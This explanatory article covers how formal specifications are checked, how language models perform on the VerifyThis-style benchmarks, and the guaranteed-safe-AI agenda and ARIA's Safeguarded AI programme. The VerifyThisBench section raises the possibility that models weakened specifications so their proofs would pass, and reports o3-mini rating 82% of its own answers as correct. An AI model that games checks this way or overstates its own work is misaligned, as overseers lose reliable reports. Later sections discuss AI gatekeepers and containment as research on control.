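*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of this in FVAPPS, an older collection of Lean tasks with automatically generated specifications. The task was to compute the fewest coins a candidate must spend to win every vote, when some voters will follow others for free. The specification required only that the answer not be negative, not exceed a certain total, and be zero in two special cases. A program that always returns 0 provably satisfies it.

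The same check would have caught several failures described earlier, including the HAGRID specification that a server could satisfy by refusing every request. But it can't show whether the lazy behaviour is a fault. Memcached, for example, is allowed to discard entries when memory is short.

Vacuity checks seem to work well alongside other methods. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) combined a language model's review of mathematical statements in Lean with numerical and vacuity checks. On three labelled datasets, the combination accepted a smaller share of incorrect statements than any other method they tried, and it caught errors that model judges had missed. On its own, a vacuity check misses most weak specifications, such as "the output is sorted", because they are neither impossible nor true of everything.

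### Equivalence to a hidden reference

A proof that a candidate specification is equivalent to the reference specification covers every input, so no one has to choose tests. CLEVER uses this method for 161 exercises from HumanEval, a widely used set of Python tasks. The model first writes a specification from the description and proves it equivalent to a reference it didn't see while writing. Then it writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. Lean checks both proofs.

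In the original experiments, the best systems completed one of the 161 tasks within ten minutes, which was to add two integers. The reference specification required result − x − y = 0, and one model's specification required result = x + y, so proving them equivalent took only a few lines of algebra.

Writing each reference took 25 minutes on average, and a colleague spent another 15 minutes reviewing it, for a total of about 107 hours. Sosso and colleagues then had three newer AI systems, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, attempt the benchmark and report any faults. They concluded that 80 of the 161 references were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

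In 48 of the 80, the fault was a slip in writing Lean. The most common slip was writing "A and B" instead of "if A, then B". Suppose the intended specification is "if a list isn't empty, the result is its largest element". With "and", it requires every list to be non-empty and the result to be the largest element, which no program can satisfy because some lists are empty. Most of the remaining faults were misreadings of the description.

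Trying to prove a program correct reveals only some of these errors. For 34 of the flawed references, the Claude-based system still wrote a program and proved that it met the reference.

For another 13 tasks, the reference was sound but the description also allowed a different reading, and no generated specification ever matched the reference. Many of these disagreements were about unusual inputs. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every reasonable reading of 105 unmatched tasks. It produced 290 specifications, and 15 of them, covering 11 tasks, matched a reference. Across all attempts, Claude wrote a specification that counted as a reasonable reading for 159 tasks but proved equivalence for only 67. The figure of 159 is less reliable than it looks because the AI system itself judged which readings were reasonable, although Sosso and colleagues inspected its work.

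The equivalence theorem also had a loophole. Under it, specifications A and B are equivalent if every program that meets A on all inputs also meets B on all inputs, and vice versa. This condition holds automatically if no program can meet either specification, so two impossible specifications count as equivalent even if they have nothing else in common. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a program that provably meets each of them.

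### Translation back into ordinary language

A reviewer who can't read Lean or Dafny might prefer to read a translation. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) automates this idea by checking that a program, a formal specification and a natural-language description agree with one another. In one of its six checks, Dafny verifies the program against the specification. In the other five, GPT-4 regenerates one of the three from another, and Clover compares the result with the original.

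Sun and colleagues wrote 60 textbook-sized examples and made four faulty versions of each. With up to ten attempts at each check, Clover accepted 52 of the 60 correct examples and none of the 240 faulty ones. It also found six errors in an existing set of Dafny programs.

Translation back into ordinary language was the less effective check on one group of faulty examples, in which Sun and colleagues had weakened the specification and left the description alone. GPT-4 caught 13 of the 60 when it translated the specification into words and compared the result with the original description. The check caught all 60 when GPT-4 instead translated the description into a new formal specification and Dafny compared the two specifications. Sun and colleagues explain that GPT-4 often overlooked missing or added information as long as two descriptions didn't contradict each other. For example, "returns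 a sorted list" doesn't contradict "sorts the list", but it omits the requirement that the elements come from the original list.

Newer models would probably compare the descriptions more carefully, but Clover can only establish that the three texts agree. If all three leave out the auction's rule for ties, they still agree. *AfterVibe* (2026) has a similar limit. It counts a written specification as correct if a model can use it to regenerate code that behaves like the original, so an accurate description of a faulty program passes.

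### Language models as judges

The method that takes the least effort is to ask a language model whether the specification matches the description. It needs no tests or reference, and it can cover requirements that nobody has written a test for. But a model judge missed 26% of the faulty specifications that the tests in Verus-SpecGym had caught. The comparison doesn't show how many faults the judge found that the tests had missed.

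There is less evidence about how well model judges agree with human experts. Stanford's *VeriBench*, a set of 884 tasks that ask for Lean versions of Python programs, uses a model to estimate how much of a human-written reference each answer covers. In a separate audit, scores from GPT-5.3-Codex had a correlation of about 0.61 with human scores, so one set accounts for about 37% of the variation in the other. The two agreed less on how to rank the answers. That may be enough to compare averages over hundreds of answers, but it's a poor basis for choosing between two entries.

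The CLEVER audit gives a more favourable picture, since the benchmark's creators accepted all of the AI systems' findings about their references. But they saw each finding with an explanation, which made it easier to agree with than a bare verdict. They also reviewed only the flagged tasks, so their agreement is little evidence about faults the systems overlooked.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Dai and colleagues asked a model for 30 specifications of the list-drop task, and only five were correct. The largest group of equivalent answers contained eight specifications, all with the faulty −1 rule, so a majority vote would have picked the wrong one.

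Their remedy is to make the model formalise the task in two artificial languages. Both languages are built from the model's own earlier attempts but divide them up differently, so the model can't copy the structure of one answer into the other. The method accepts a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Compared with the best of three simpler methods, this raised the share of accepted specifications that were both sound and complete by 12.0% on one set of tasks and 42.9% on another. The accepted specifications that allowed all the correct outputs rejected 98.6% of mutants on the first set and 96.2% on the second.

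The method needs no tests or reference, but Dai and colleagues needed correct outputs and mutants to find out that it worked. They also say that a match with the user's intent "cannot be checked automatically". If the description leaves something out, specifications written from it may omit it too, even in two very different formal languages.

### Where the intent comes from

Each method relies on some other source for the intent, and a wrong specification can pass if that source has a gap. The table shows how a sorting specification requiring only that the output be sorted could pass.

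| Method | Source of the intent | How "sorted" alone could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong outputs | Whoever labels the examples | Every wrong output is a reordering of the right one |
| Mutated programs | A program that people assume is correct | The mutants misplace elements but never lose any |
| Vacuity checks | The general expectation that a specification can be met and rules something out | Some outputs are sorted and others aren't |
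| Equivalence proof | The reference specification | The reference has the same omission |
| Translation back | The original description and the model that compares the two texts | "Returns a sorted list" passes for "sorts the list" |
| Model as judge | The description and the model's reading of it | The model overlooks the omission |

Vacuity checks need the least knowledge, since almost nobody wants an impossible specification. They also establish the least about what the program should do.

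### How much is left for people to review?

The methods in the table have different gaps, so a specification that gets past one may fail another. For example, in Clover's hardest group of 60 faulty examples, Sun and colleagues had weakened the specification and the description together. After ten attempts, the five checks that involve GPT-4 caught 21, 30, 4, 43 and 18 of them. If the checks had missed faults independently of each other, about four examples should have passed all five, but none did. Combining imperfect checks can therefore make a good filter. Sosso and colleagues also recommend combining methods, and found that trying to write a program for a specification exposed faults that the equivalence proof had missed.

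Experts also misjudge specifications. Half of CLEVER's references were arguably wrong, even though one expert had written each and another had reviewed it. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the common elements of two lists, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the result to occur in both lists, but didn't require the result to include every common element. An automatic test showed that an empty result would always satisfy it.

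Machines can also make the remaining human work easier. Lahiri argues that when a tool has to consult the user, its questions should settle as much as possible, and cites TiCoder, which uses tests to clarify what a user wants. For sorting, a tool could ask whether 1 1 1 is an acceptable output for the input 3 1 2. A user can answer "no" without reading a formula, and that answer shows that "the output is sorted" is not a complete specification.

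On this view, people would only need to answer a few well-chosen questions and read the most important statements. *Counting by the Book* (2026), a Lean verification of Alaska's ranked-choice elections, already divides the work in roughly this way. Language models helped construct the proofs and some of the statements. The researchers wrote or personally reviewed all the major definitions and theorem statements, and they considered this the part that required human judgement.

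The evidence for low-effort checks comes mostly from short, self-contained exercises whose purpose people had already worked out. HumanEval and Codeforces supply clear descriptions and correct answers, and the Codeforces hacks exist because many competitors spent time looking for mistakes. Most of the faulty specifications in these studies were accidental or written deliberately as test cases. None of the experiments measured how well the checks hold up against someone with money at stake, who could keep adjusting a specification until it passed every known check.

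A new system has no such set of answers. If asked, HAGRID's users could easily say whether the server may keep a deleted address in its records. But if a tool generated its tests from a model in which deletion only hides the address, nothing in the model would lead to a test that raises the question.

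## How much of a VerifyThis challenge can AI systems now solve?

In their report on the 2019 competition, Dross and colleagues described VerifyThis tasks as "beyond the capabilities of fully automatic verification", because a human expert had to encode the program, the specification and the invariants in a suitable way. Language models can now attempt all of this encoding, but the description still held in 2025, when researchers tried models on past challenges and nearly all the first attempts failed. Models have since become good at writing small programs and proofs for specifications that someone else supplies. It is much less clear whether they can handle a whole challenge, starting from ordinary language.

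### VerifyThisBench

VerifyThisBench, released in May 2025 and revised in October, is a benchmark of tasks from past VerifyThis challenges. A model gets a task description in ordinary language and writes a specification, a program and a proof for one of seven verification tools. If the tool rejects the answer, the model gets the tool's output and tries again, for up to five rounds.

In the first version, OpenAI's o3-mini passed 3.62% of the tasks at the first attempt and 9.37% after five rounds. Many of the models' answers didn't compile, so the tool never checked the proof. Averaged over nine models, the pass rate after feedback was 18.1% with the bounded model checker CBMC. With the deductive verifiers, it was 8.2% for Verus, 4.5% for Dafny and 0.4% for VeriFast.

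These models are now more than a year old, and there don't seem to be any published results for 2026 models on this benchmark. The figures may also overstate the 2025 models' ability, because the organisers publish solutions to past challenges and some of these could have been in the training data.

A verification tool can accept an answer whose specification doesn't fit the problem. The benchmark's creators therefore had each model check whether its own accepted answers matched the problem description. After feedback, the models rated 43% of them as matching, on average. The creators inspected some accepted answers by hand and thought most models' self-assessments were honest, except those of o3-mini, which rated 82% of its accepted answers as matching. Even if all of o3-mini's positive ratings were correct, it solved only about 7.7% of the tasks.

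The tools with the highest pass rates did badly on this measure. Seven of the nine models approved less than 27% of their accepted CBMC answers, and seven approved less than 10% of their accepted Verus answers. Claude approved 76% of its Dafny answers but none of its Verus answers. For CBMC, a likely reason is that it checks only the assertions in the program, so an answer with few assertions passes easily.

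Feedback may have made the specifications worse. Claude approved 88% of its accepted first attempts but 45% of its accepted answers after feedback. DeepSeek's share fell from 91% to 46%, though GPT-4o's rose from 13% to 28%. The creators suggest that feedback made some models less overconfident. Another possibility is that models weakened their specifications to make the proofs succeed, since the verifier's feedback concerns only the proof.

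VerifyThisBenchXS is an easier version of the benchmark, in which each task is a human solution with one part removed. Of its 481 tasks, 195 lack the program and its proof, 196 lack the specification, and 90 lack a loop invariant. The table shows the share of these tasks that each model passed after feedback. The last column shows the share of accepted answers on the main benchmark that the model itself approved.

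| Model | Program and proof missing | Specification missing | Invariant missing | Own answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.3% | 8.7% | 4.4% | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.1% | 3.6% | 2.2% | 20% |
| o3-mini | 7.2% | 5.1% | 7.8% | 82% |
| o4-mini | 13.3% | 15.3% | 15.6% | 36% |
| Claude | 12.8% | 15.8% | 7.8% | 45% |
| Gemini | 5.1% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 34% |
| Llama | 11.8% | 13.3% | 5.6% | 16% |
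| DeepSeek | 16.4% | 17.9% | 11.1% | 46% |
| Qwen | 3.1% | 3.6% | 0% | 75% |
| Average | 9.3% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 43% |

The models did slightly better at filling in a missing specification than at anything else. It is doubtful that this shows, as the creators suggest, that models are most effective at reasoning about what a program is supposed to do. The lead over writing the program and proof is 0.2 percentage points, or about three answers across all nine models. The test also gives credit for any specification the tool accepts, so a postcondition that requires almost nothing would pass when a working program and proof are already in place.

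### When someone else writes the specification

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2026) tested models on an easier task, vericoding, in which the model gets a formal specification and writes a program together with a proof that the program meets it. They presented *A benchmark for vericoding* at a workshop of the programming-languages conference POPL in January 2026.

The benchmark that Bursuc (2025) had reported the previous September contained 12,504 specifications. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, though the tasks differ between languages. Adding a description in ordinary language made no significant difference, which makes sense because once the specification is fixed, a model can write the proof without being told what the program is for. Models did even better at verifying existing Dafny programs, where the success rate rose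 from 68% to 96% in a year.

Lean was the hardest of the three languages, but Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis at MIT, found that models could do far better there. Yao selected 423 of the Lean tasks and compared two procedures:

- **Repeated prompting**, as in the original benchmark. The model gets five attempts. After a failure, it sees the failed code and the error messages. Reasoning is switched off.
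- **An agent.** The model can reason before it answers, keeps the whole conversation, and can search Lean's mathematical library for facts that a proof needs. Each round counts as one call, and the model gets ten.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the best results under both procedures:

| Source of the tasks | Number of tasks | Repeated prompting | Agent, ten calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on very large numbers | 62 | 9.7% | 19.4% |
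| VerifiedCogen, from JetBrains Research | 172 | 33.1% | 75.0% |
| VERINA | 189 | 21.7% | 60.3% |
| All | 423 | 24.6% | 60.3% |

With 50 calls per task, GPT-5.4 solved 95.0%, or about 402 of the 423 tasks. Yao estimates that the ten-call run cost about $65, or 15 cents a task. Stronger models might have done better, but Yao left out GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 because their output didn't suit the original set-up.

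Yao changed the reasoning, the memory, the library search and the number of calls at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped most. The tree search in the thesis's title made less difference. In its better version, a main agent starts several helpers and decides which should continue. This version solved a wider range of moderately difficult tasks with less computation, but a single agent working without interruption did better on the hardest ones.

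VERINA shows how quickly proof-writing has improved. In 2025, the best model wrote correct proofs for 4.9% of the benchmark's tasks with one attempt at each. A year later, GPT-5.4 wrote both the program and the proof for 60.3% with ten calls. Some of the gain must come from the extra attempts, but the 4.9% figure is clearly out of date.

A machine can score this kind of test almost by itself. The specification is fixed, so the model can't make the task easier by changing it. Yao's set-up also rejected answers that used known ways to avoid the proof, such as adding an unproved axiom or using Lean's marker for an unfinished proof.

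However, a score of 95% is little evidence that the specifications were good. It does show that at least 95% of them could be satisfied, but a weak specification would have made a task easier. Yao excluded several parts of the original benchmark because their specifications were translated automatically from informal sources or came partly from GitHub code collections. One of these parts was based on CLEVER, whose references turned out to contain many errors. Even in two of the three remaining sets, a language model had translated the specifications into Lean from another verification language.

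The difference between 95% and o3-mini's 9.37% also can't be attributed entirely to writing specifications, because Yao tested a newer model, gave it more attempts and more help, and used different problems in a single language. The third VerifyThis challenge of the day usually involves concurrency, and Yao's description of the three sets doesn't suggest that they cover it. Researchers would have to give the same model the same problems with and without a specification to isolate the effect of writing one.

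Even that experiment would be hard to interpret for VerifyThis, because the organisers often supply part of the specification. In the nearest-smaller-values task, they wrote out the three required properties as formulas, so a model would only have to translate them into a tool's language. In the segment challenge, teams had to define "as long as possible" themselves. A model could be good at translating formulas and still be poor at writing such definitions.

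### When the model writes the specification

The 2026 results for models that write their own specifications range from fairly good to very poor. Agarwal and colleagues report that on the Codeforces problems in Verus-SpecGym, the best model's specifications passed every test in 77.8% of tasks, while those from open-source models did so in only 21.5% to 25.5%. Some faulty specifications left out assumptions about the input, while others accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones.

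Results on Stanford's VeriBench are much less encouraging. All the files that the coding agents Codex and Claude Code generated passed Lean's type checker, so they were well-formed. But their theorems matched the reference theorems poorly, with an estimated score of at most 0.105, where 1 would be a full match. In another version of the results, letting agents correct themselves improved on single attempts by 14.3%, but the score for covering the reference theorems stayed at 0.11 or below. So feedback from a proof checker seems to help with proofs more than with deciding what to prove.

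The two benchmarks measure different things, which probably explains much of the gap. The tests in Verus-SpecGym can miss faults, so the 77.8% is probably too high. VeriBench compares theorems with a reference, but an adequate specification can differ substantially from the reference, so Stanford's scores may be too low.

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) introduces the test closest to the VerifyThis format, with 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python for which a model must write its own specification. A solution passes only if the specification covers the requirements and a verifier accepts the program. This catches failures that the verifier alone would miss. The paper also proposes a method that guides the model in writing the specification, then uses the verifier's feedback to repair the program. The method raised the success rate, but repair had limited effect when the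 specification was inadequate. The paper identifies specification quality as a remaining bottleneck, even with models from 2026.

None of these tests shows that a current model would fail a VerifyThis challenge, and a good agent might well solve an easy one from start to finish, including the specification. But no published experiment has measured how often current models do this when experts judge the solutions.

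### AI at the 2026 competition

The 2026 competition in Turin, which had 24 teams according to LMF, could have supplied some of this evidence. The call, *VerifyThis 2026* (Ayoun, 2026), again allowed teams to use AI tools if they named the tools in their solutions.

The organisers gave the "Most Impressive Use of AI" prize to Nicolas Klose, who competed alone under the name NaginAI. The VerifyThis archive lists no such prize for 2024, when the special awards went to a tool and a contributed problem. AI had evidently become prominent enough for the organisers to single it out.

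The prize reveals little about what AI can do in the competition. The VerifyThis awards list names the winners but omits the judges' reasons and the AI tools each team declared. It doesn't show how many tasks Klose completed or how much of the work a model did. It also doesn't show whether The Steelmakers, who won the main prize, worked without AI, since any of the 24 teams could have used it.

VerifyThis requires solutions to mention which AI tools the team used, but not what the team used them for. A team that asked a model to look up a command could make the same declaration as one that let a model write everything.

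This also makes the 2026 results hard to compare with those of earlier years. A rise in the number of complete solutions could come from AI, better verifiers or easier problems. The format of the challenges doesn't seem to have changed much. The call for problems (Ayoun 2025, *VerifyThis26*) described three rounds of 60 to 120 minutes, with tasks of increasing difficulty. If teams may use AI, the organisers would need to try each problem with an AI agent as well as by hand, since a task that takes an expert an hour may take an agent a few minutes.

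### What changes for the judges

If AI helps more teams finish, the number of proved tasks will distinguish fewer of them, as already happened with the basic half of the 2018 text-editor challenge. The judges would then have to rely more on whether each specification is adequate, which they find hardest to check.

The judges would also have more to read. In 2019, they interviewed 13 teams for 20 to 30 minutes each, or between 4 and 7 hours in total. At the same pace, 24 teams would take 8 to 12 hours. The 2026 schedule had one day for discussing and evaluating the solutions.

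A long proof doesn't necessarily add to the judge's work, because the proof checker verifies it, but the definitions used in the specification do. A specification for sorting might require the output to be sorted and a permutation of the input, with "permutation" defined further down the file. If that definition only compares the lengths of the two lists, the specification accepts 1 1 1 as a sorted version of 3 1 2. A judge who trusts the name will miss the error. People make such mistakes too, but a model can write many more definitions in 90 minutes than a team can, and someone has to read each one that the specification uses.

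Unproved assumptions are easier to deal with, and the questionnaire already covers them. A team may not know that a model inserted one, but a program can list most of them, much as Yao's set-up searched for ways around the proof.

The interviews may lose the most value. They are useful because the team normally wrote the specification and can explain the choices behind it. If a model wrote it and the team had no time to study it, the team can explain it little better than the judges can. Asking the model to explain its own specification is a poor substitute, as o3-mini's approval of 82% of its answers suggests.

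Judges could test how well a team understands its specification by asking about particular cases. For the sorting example, they could ask whether the specification accepts 1 1 1 and then check the answer with the tool. They could also ask which definitions a model wrote and which of those the team changed. The 2019 questionnaire already asked how much human effort went into each solution, and that question matters more if a model may have done most of the work.

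It's unclear whether a team should lose marks for failing to explain a specification. A specification is equally adequate whoever wrote it, and the official criteria don't mention understanding. But a wrong answer in the interview removes one of the judges' reasons to trust the solution, and they have little time to look for others.

The competition's second aim, to evaluate how usable verification tools are, also becomes harder to pursue when a model writes the invariants instead of the team. The result then depends on how well the model can write in the verifier's language rather than on how well people can work with the verifier, so a tool that people find awkward could do well if there are enough examples for models to learn from.

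## Can the safety of an AI system be written as a specification?

The lists, trees and locks in VerifyThis challenges exist entirely inside a computer. Most fears about advanced AI concern harm to people in the outside world, and a specification can rule out such harm only if someone has described that world mathematically. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a general scheme for doing so.

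### A world model, a safety specification and a verifier

The scheme has three parts:

- The world model describes what could happen as a result of each of the AI system's outputs. It should cover every effect that matters to the safety specification. Where exact prediction isn't feasible, it should allow for too many possibilities rather than too few.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, often as a limit on the probability of a bad one. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave the choice of limit to collective deliberation.
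- The verifier shows that the AI system satisfies the specification, provided that the world behaves like the world model. It may produce a formal proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure. A weaker option is an estimate that approaches such a bound as computing time grows.

In simplified form, a strong guarantee looks like this:

```
for every world model M in the set W:
    the probability that system S violates specification φ in M is at most ε
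```

W contains several models because some kinds of uncertainty cannot be quantified. Each model contains ordinary probabilities. If ε is 0, the guarantee resembles the usual claim that a program meets its specification, except that the proof also depends on W.

If the guarantee comes with a formal proof, a proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that such a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people can rely on it without understanding the AI system or the proof. But the checker takes W, φ and ε as given, so people have to judge whether any of the models resembles the real world, whether φ captures what they mean by safety, and whether ε is low enough. A checker could confirm that a simple model is a sound simplification of a more detailed one, but people would still have to trust the detailed one.

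Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 1, people judge the system by intuition, and at level 2, a black-box AI interprets a specification written in ordinary language. Neither level gives a proof checker a formal statement to check. At level 3, experts write formal specifications for a few limited properties. At level 4, the specification is written in logic, but a neural network decides what counts as, say, a person, so a proof would protect whatever the network labels as a person. Level 7 would encode everything that humans might want in every context.

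In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already made the stronger claim that the only path to guaranteed safe and controlled AGI (artificial general intelligence) is to build systems that provably satisfy requirements set by humans. They start from the premise that an AGI's computations endanger people only by leading to harmful actions. They argue that if engineers can model physical, digital and social systems precisely, they can define which actions are allowed and demand a proof that each action the AGI recommends is allowed, even if nobody understands how the AGI works.

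Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that only proof can guarantee safe AGI depends on what counts as a guarantee. They distinguish a world where AGI turns out to be safe from one where humanity has extremely high confidence that it is. If only a proof can give that confidence, their conclusion follows almost by definition, but other methods might still produce a safe AGI without a guarantee. The premise that engineers can model social systems precisely is much more doubtful.

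Tegmark describes a small success in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. An automated tool extracted the algorithm from a neural network that had learned to add, and wrote it as Python code. His group then used Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. He concludes that such proofs may be feasible more widely, and that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal. But the specification was easy to write in this case because everyone agrees on what addition is.

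### From memory safety to "no serious harm"

The properties in this table run from the easiest to specify to the hardest. Each formal version still permits something that nobody wants.

| Property | A formal version | Unwanted behaviour it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety of a component | On every input, the program reads and writes only memory that it has allocated and not yet freed | A login server admits people without a password |
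| Access rules for an agent that uses tools | The agent uses a file, tool or network address only if it holds a permission for that use at that moment | An agent that may read medical records and send email sends the records to a stranger |
| Physical limit on a controller | The water in a tank never gets hotter than 90°C | The heater never switches on |
| "Does no serious harm" | Each action raises the probability that someone dies within a year by at most ε, compared with doing nothing | The system takes a ventilator from one patient to save another |

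For memory safety, the world model is little more than the definition of the programming language. A fuller specification can rule out the passwordless server. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from a British government research agency, sketches one for SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote machines. The server must process each input according to the SSH standard or reject it, and may open a session only after an authorised user has authenticated. But like one of the HAGRID specifications, this sketch allows a server that rejects everyone. A team would have to add a requirement that authorised users can log in.

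ARIA's sketch of access rules uses capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each allow a particular use of a resource. An agent can pass on only the authority it has. ARIA assumes that an attacker may control the agent and aims only to limit the damage, so nobody has to define good behaviour. In the medical example, each permission is reasonable but the combination is dangerous. A rule that records must never leave the hospital would prevent the leak, but it would also stop the agent from sending a patient's file to her new doctor.

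Another of ARIA's suggested targets is a system in which every output of an AI model must pass through a series of checks. The proof would show that no output can avoid the checks, but not that the checks are effective. It would still hold if they approved every output.

The physical limit requires some physics, though not necessarily much. Suppose the water warms by at most 3 degrees a minute with the heater on and never warms with it off. The controller reads the temperature once a minute and leaves the heater on only if the reading is 87 or below. If the water starts at 90 or below, there are two cases:

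1. The reading is 87 or below. The water warms by at most 3 degrees, so it stays at or below 90.
2. The reading is above 87. The heater is off, so the water gets no hotter.

"The temperature is at most 90" is therefore an invariant, like the loop invariants in program proofs. It would hold even if a neural network ran the heater, as long as a simple switch cut the power above 87. But if the thermometer reads 5 degrees too low, the heater can stay on at 92. The checker would still accept the proof, because the world model assumes an accurate thermometer.

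Engineers could also require a minimum temperature to exclude the heater that never switches on. The proof would then have to assume that the heater warms the water at some minimum rate, and a broken heating element would make that assumption false.

"Does no serious harm" is much harder to specify. The version in the table follows an example form from Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, which sets an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. Suppose two patients need the only ventilator, and whoever doesn't have it will die. The probability that someone dies is 1 whether or not the system moves the ventilator, so the specification allows the system to take it from the patient who is using it.

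Limiting the added risk to each person separately would forbid that, but small risks can add up. If ε is one in a million and a chatbot gives a billion answers a year, the specification could allow about 1,000 extra deaths a year.

Deaths are easy to define, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers could use a measurable substitute, such as hospital admissions, but a medical chatbot could reduce admissions by persuading sick people to stay at home. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate, especially for a system that is good at planning.

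### What the critics say, and how far the replies go

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that formal verification deduces its results from fully specified rules, which rarely exist for the real world. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules. Even if they did, a prover would also need accurate data about the world's initial state.

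*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that a safety proof would still be relevant after the next revision of physics. He also suspects that any AGI design simple enough to prove safe would need an infeasible amount of computing. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says one kind of proposal would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety.

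These objections are strongest against the last property in the table and weakest against the first. Engineers have already verified security-critical software. ARIA cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified vehicle control systems, including one on a crewed helicopter, withstood intense attacks by testers. The main obstacle to verifying such software has been the labour required. ARIA estimates that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. AI may reduce that sharply.

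One reply for the harder properties is to use a conservative model. The heater proof uses a limit on how fast the temperature can rise, not a prediction of the temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people similarly. The model allows a range of human behaviour, and the verifier checks every possibility in it. This avoids predicting what anyone will do, but it can make a system useless. If the model allows any pedestrian to leap into the road at any moment, a self-driving car can never pass a busy pavement.

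Another reply is to include the uncertainty in the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in a million guarantees a probability of 99.9%, but one in a thousand guarantees only 36.8%. Someone still has to estimate the error rate, and there would be little data for the unprecedented situations that Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create.

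Developers can also limit the guarantee to a particular domain. A self-driving car could satisfy a full set of rules in the situations its designers modelled and a smaller set elsewhere. Monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still held, and a backup system would take over if they didn't. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the worry about physics similarly. Current physical theories are very accurate in some domains, and a specification can require the system to stay within those domains.

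They concede that even perfect physics wouldn't be enough, since whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells. This supports Hatfield-Dodds's point about biology. One of their proposed near-term projects is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. That is feasible if the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, but the machine could still make an equally dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

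AI could also help to write the specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues expect it to suggest new ones, criticise them, and find cases where two candidates give different results. In the audit of CLEVER, AI systems found faults in half of the reference specifications, which suggests that this can work. But those specifications came with short descriptions of simple functions. No comparable description of "harm" exists, so reviewers would often have to decide what they want before they could judge whether a specification was wrong.

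Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI is capable enough to carry out dangerous plans reliably, people should be able to build a sufficiently accurate model of the world. This doesn't follow, because an AI needs to predict the results of only one workable plan to cause a disaster, whereas a safety proof has to cover every action the AI might take. Their better argument is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit, so critics can examine them.

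### What happened to Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million ARIA programme that began in 2024 under Dalrymple. According to Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan was to combine scientific world models and proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The programme aimed to provide the kind of quantitative guarantees people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

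Much of the early work on specifications concerned the languages for writing them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on theory lists 22 projects that together are meant to define languages for world models, probabilistic specifications and proof certificates. A better language makes it possible to express a limit on harm but doesn't settle what counts as harm. The programme also funded six teams to study, among other things, how specifications can reflect society's values. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) announced that nine more teams would work on guarantees for applications in safety-critical areas.

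ARIA changed the plan that November. In the agency's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why it had dropped a competition to award £18 million to a machine-learning team. Frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He suggested a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure as a first demonstration. ARIA later cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications, such as energy networks, and moved the focus to cybersecurity. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, says that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

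The programme has therefore moved towards the top of the table, where specifications are easiest to write. ARIA doesn't give the difficulty of specifying harm as a reason, so the change is weak evidence for the critics. The new focus is also limited, because ARIA's argument that defenders can win through proof applies only to attacks on the behaviour of code, not to methods such as tricking employees. ARIA estimates that code-based attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

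Ammann expects people's trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI produces more of the proofs. Part of the programme develops tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. In its May 2026 call, ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete and a threat model may omit real attacks. Funded teams work in eight-week cycles, and an independent red team spends one week of each trying to break what they have built. ARIA also assesses the "precision and completeness of the specification" and requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs.

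By late 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. According to its funding page, ARIA is inviting further proposals in quarterly batches, with an autumn cut-off of 31 October. The programme is due to end in late 2027. The programme page has no red-team results yet, so it isn't clear how often attackers will get in through gaps in specifications that teams have proved their software meets.

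## How should a provable-safety prize divide the work between a checker and a jury?

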